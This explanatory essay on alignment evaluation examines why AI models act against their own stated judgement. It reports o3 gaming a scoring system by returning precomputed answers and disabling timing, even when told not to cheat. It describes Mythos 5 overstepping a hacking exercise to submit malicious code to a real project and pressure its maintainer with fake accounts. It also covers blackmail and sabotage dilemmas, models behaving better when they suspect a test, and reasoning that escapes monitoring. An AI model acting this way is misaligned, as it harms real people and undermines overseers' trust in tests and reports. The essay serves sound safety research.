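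Sampling can test for inability. If the better response almost never appears in many attempts, even when the prompt asks for it directly, the model probably can't produce it. To test whether the model is failing to apply its judgement or is disposed to act against it, researchers can have it give its verdict immediately before it acts, in the same context. If it had only failed to apply its judgement, it should now behave better. If its behavior doesn't improve, or it finds reasons to set its verdict aside, its disposition is the likelier cause.

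This second test is imperfect, because a question about ethics also hints that someone may be watching. Researchers could check for this effect by telling some copies of the model that nobody will review the run. If those copies behave worse than the others, inattention is not the model's only problem.

### Knowing the right move

Models fail to act on what they know even when no ethical question is involved. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) call this the knowing–doing gap. They studied it in tic-tac-toe and in bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts, such as slot machines.

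Say one machine has paid an average of 0.6 over ten plays, and another paid nothing on its only play. A standard rule for such problems adds a bonus to each machine's average to encourage the player to try neglected ones:

$$\text{score} = \text{average payout} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

Here $t$ is the total number of plays and $n$ is the number on that machine. The familiar machine scores 1.29 and the neglected one 2.19, so the player should try the neglected one. A model with a knowing–doing gap could work out both scores and the right choice, then pick the familiar machine. Schmied and colleagues also found greediness, the habit of sticking with whatever has paid best so far.

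Using reinforcement learning to fine-tune models on their own written reasoning narrowed the gap between judging which move is right and making it. These games reward the right move, so training for reward brings the models' actions closer to good judgement. If cheating earned more reward, the same kind of training could move their actions away from that judgement.

### A model that said its plan was not what the user wanted

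METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do unaided, asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already computed, and that stopped the system from timing it properly. Yet METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that when o3 was asked whether a plan of this sort adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

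How often an early version of o3 cheated varied widely between tasks. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On another set, where it could see the whole scoring program, it cheated more than 43 times as often, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run.

METR then added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that this scenario was contrived and that o3 may not have believed the stakes were real.

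Inability explains little of this, because handing in a slower program or admitting defeat takes no special skill. Unapplied judgement doesn't explain it well either, because o3 cheated even when it was told beforehand not to. Without that instruction, the explanation would be plausible, because METR asked for o3's opinion only after it had written its plan, and a model might notice on rereading what it had missed while writing. Disposition is therefore the best explanation, at least for this task. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what users wanted, so its judgement was also at fault there.

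METR suggests that its tests are more like the environments in which developers train models to get high scores than the conversations used to teach good behaviour. Cheating continued after o3. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported cheating in all of the institute's tests of hacking ability.

### A replay of the July 2026 incident

That same month, UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to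 put pressure on the project's maintainer. UK AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation to compare what the model did with what it said. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary to give the model room to continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.

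The researchers gave the model the same summary and either let it continue working or asked it directly about the maintainer. The model had the same information in both cases, so ignorance could not explain a difference between its answers and its actions. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 per model, and counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and outside the exercise more often than not. With all 16, it still continued in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it continued in three of 25 runs.

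Mythos 5 was the worst case but not the only one. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that somebody was testing its alignment.

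### Why Mythos 5 carried on

Inability is even less plausible here than with o3, because the model only had to stop. The other two explanations both have some support. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model seems not to have considered such harm at all, as we would expect if it could judge the harm but didn't apply that judgement.

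When models did raise it, they often concluded that the maintainer or the surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments for this. The most common was that the maintainer must be an AI planted by the organisers because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers keep such files.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning the model's conclusions depended partly on which ones would let it finish the task. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. And every clearly invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

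The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so a model that concluded this had good arguments available and little need for bad ones. A model that had learned to expect everything in a hacking exercise to be staged would also make errors in one direction, even without any pull towards finishing the task. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which the mistaken belief at least began with the testers, who told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access when a misconfiguration had in fact connected them.

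Sixteen facts that made the attack plainly harmful did not change Mythos 5's conduct, but an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. The model obeyed a stated limit far better than it worked one out. Developers can't list every prohibition in advance, so this obedience offers little reassurance about unsupervised work.

### Stated values and revealed values

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices. The AISI replay applies this distinction to models, but it also shows that a model's stated preferences depend on how and when someone asks about them.

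When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly contradicted their answers by attacking. The mismatch was slight at most for Mythos 5.1 and two OpenAI models. The question about harming a real person may be leading, so its wording could explain some of the larger mismatch found with that question.

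The model's judgement also changed during the task. For the 25 Mythos 5 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer after every turn. It answered more often that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this. A ranking test in a fresh conversation would therefore miss the judgement the model reaches 40 turns into a frustrating task.

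A model may also describe a character's values without fully taking on that character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should act. The models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI it played in a story had a name other than Claude.

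Values revealed by a model's behavior also need interpretation. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the other runs included no such attempt.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
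|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not permitted |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 went through with the attack, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same disposition might carry it out. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it correctly described its tool results as fabricated and might act differently in a real exercise.

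### When better judgement does improve conduct

The strongest evidence for a link between judgement and behaviour comes from training. Kutasov and colleagues were trying to stop Claude models from misbehaving in three fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

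The first training set, roughly 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. The next set consisted of conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI, with no tools or temptation of its own, only gave advice.

| Training data | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
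| No extra training | 22% |
| Examples of declining similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| A larger set of these, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without a final rewrite of each answer | 19% |

The advice data matched the best of the other datasets with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it gave better results on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's earlier safety training was mostly ordinary chat, and Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models misbehaved because that training did not cover situations where the model could act using tools. Even so, training on the right kind of chat did improve behaviour in those situations.

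This is good evidence that teaching a model to judge can change what it does. It doesn't show that a model with good judgement will behave well, because the experiment tested the effect of training, not whether a test score predicts behaviour. The last row of the table shows that the advice data barely helped without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. If both versions of the model would pick the right advice from a pair, a ranking test would not detect the nineteenfold difference in their behaviour.

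Ranking also worked poorly for choosing training data. When the team selected examples with the preference model that scored responses in Anthropic's RLHF, misbehaviour fell less than when they used a prompted judge to remove examples where the AI gave in. The researchers believe that both the preference model and Claude itself judged proper behaviour poorly in these situations.

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating, which is how METR explains o3's behavior. Most of their experiments used mid-sized and small Claude models.

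Other work has found improvements that carry over to new settings. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents devised training methods for ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But the project chose faults that public benchmarks already measured, so its results are weaker evidence about faults that nobody has learned to measure.

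Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios close to the blackmail test. It almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

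So Lindsey's remark and the advice experiment are compatible. Some training carries over and much of it doesn't, and the examples alone don't show which kind a developer has. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on documents they were trained on beforehand. The same good choices were consistent with more than one set of values, and a model's answers on a ranking test can be too.

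### What other tests have to add

Failures on a ranking test are worth investigating because they can show that a model lacks some moral or practical knowledge, or that it disagrees with the people who wrote the test. Ranking tests can also show whether a model is fit to judge a certain kind of response. If a model passes but later behaves badly, ignorance is unlikely to be the cause.

The next step is on-policy testing, in which developers count how many of the model's own responses to the same prompts are safe and honest. This detects models that can't write such responses, as well as models that rank two stored responses correctly but would write neither. But a short reply to a single question puts little pressure on a model to do anything wrong.

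Mythos 5 and o3 misbehaved on long tasks with tools, where the permitted approach was hard and a forbidden one was available. Behavioural tests need to include those conditions. The tests are also more useful if researchers both question the model and let it act from the same point in the task, as in the AISI replay, because researchers can then see whether the model judged correctly when it misbehaved.

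Such tests need many runs. A model that misbehaves in one task out of 1,000 has a 74% chance of completing 300 independent runs without an incident, and Opus 5.5's clean record is based on 300 runs. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models as coding assistants in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and confirmed no cases of sabotage. Results like these set an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves in similar situations, and the number of runs determines how low that limit can be.

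Passing a behavioural test is even weaker evidence of alignment if misaligned models can recognise the test. Suppose that aligned models pass 98% of the time and misaligned ones 40% of the time. If a model has a 50% chance of being aligned before the test, a pass raises that chance to 71%. But suppose half of the misaligned models recognise the test and behave well for that reason, while the rest still pass 40% of the time. The pass rate among misaligned models rises to 70%, and a pass raises the chance of alignment to only 58%. A failure is still strong evidence of misalignment, since it lowers the chance of alignment to about 6%.

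This is a practical problem with the newest models. In only 2% of the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. Later Claude models wrote this much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much comes from better recognition of tests.

The researchers could ask the question only because the models wrote down their suspicions that they were being tested. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, its written reasoning will look the same as that of a model that behaves well everywhere. Lindsey's team is now working on ways to monitor a model's internal activations directly.
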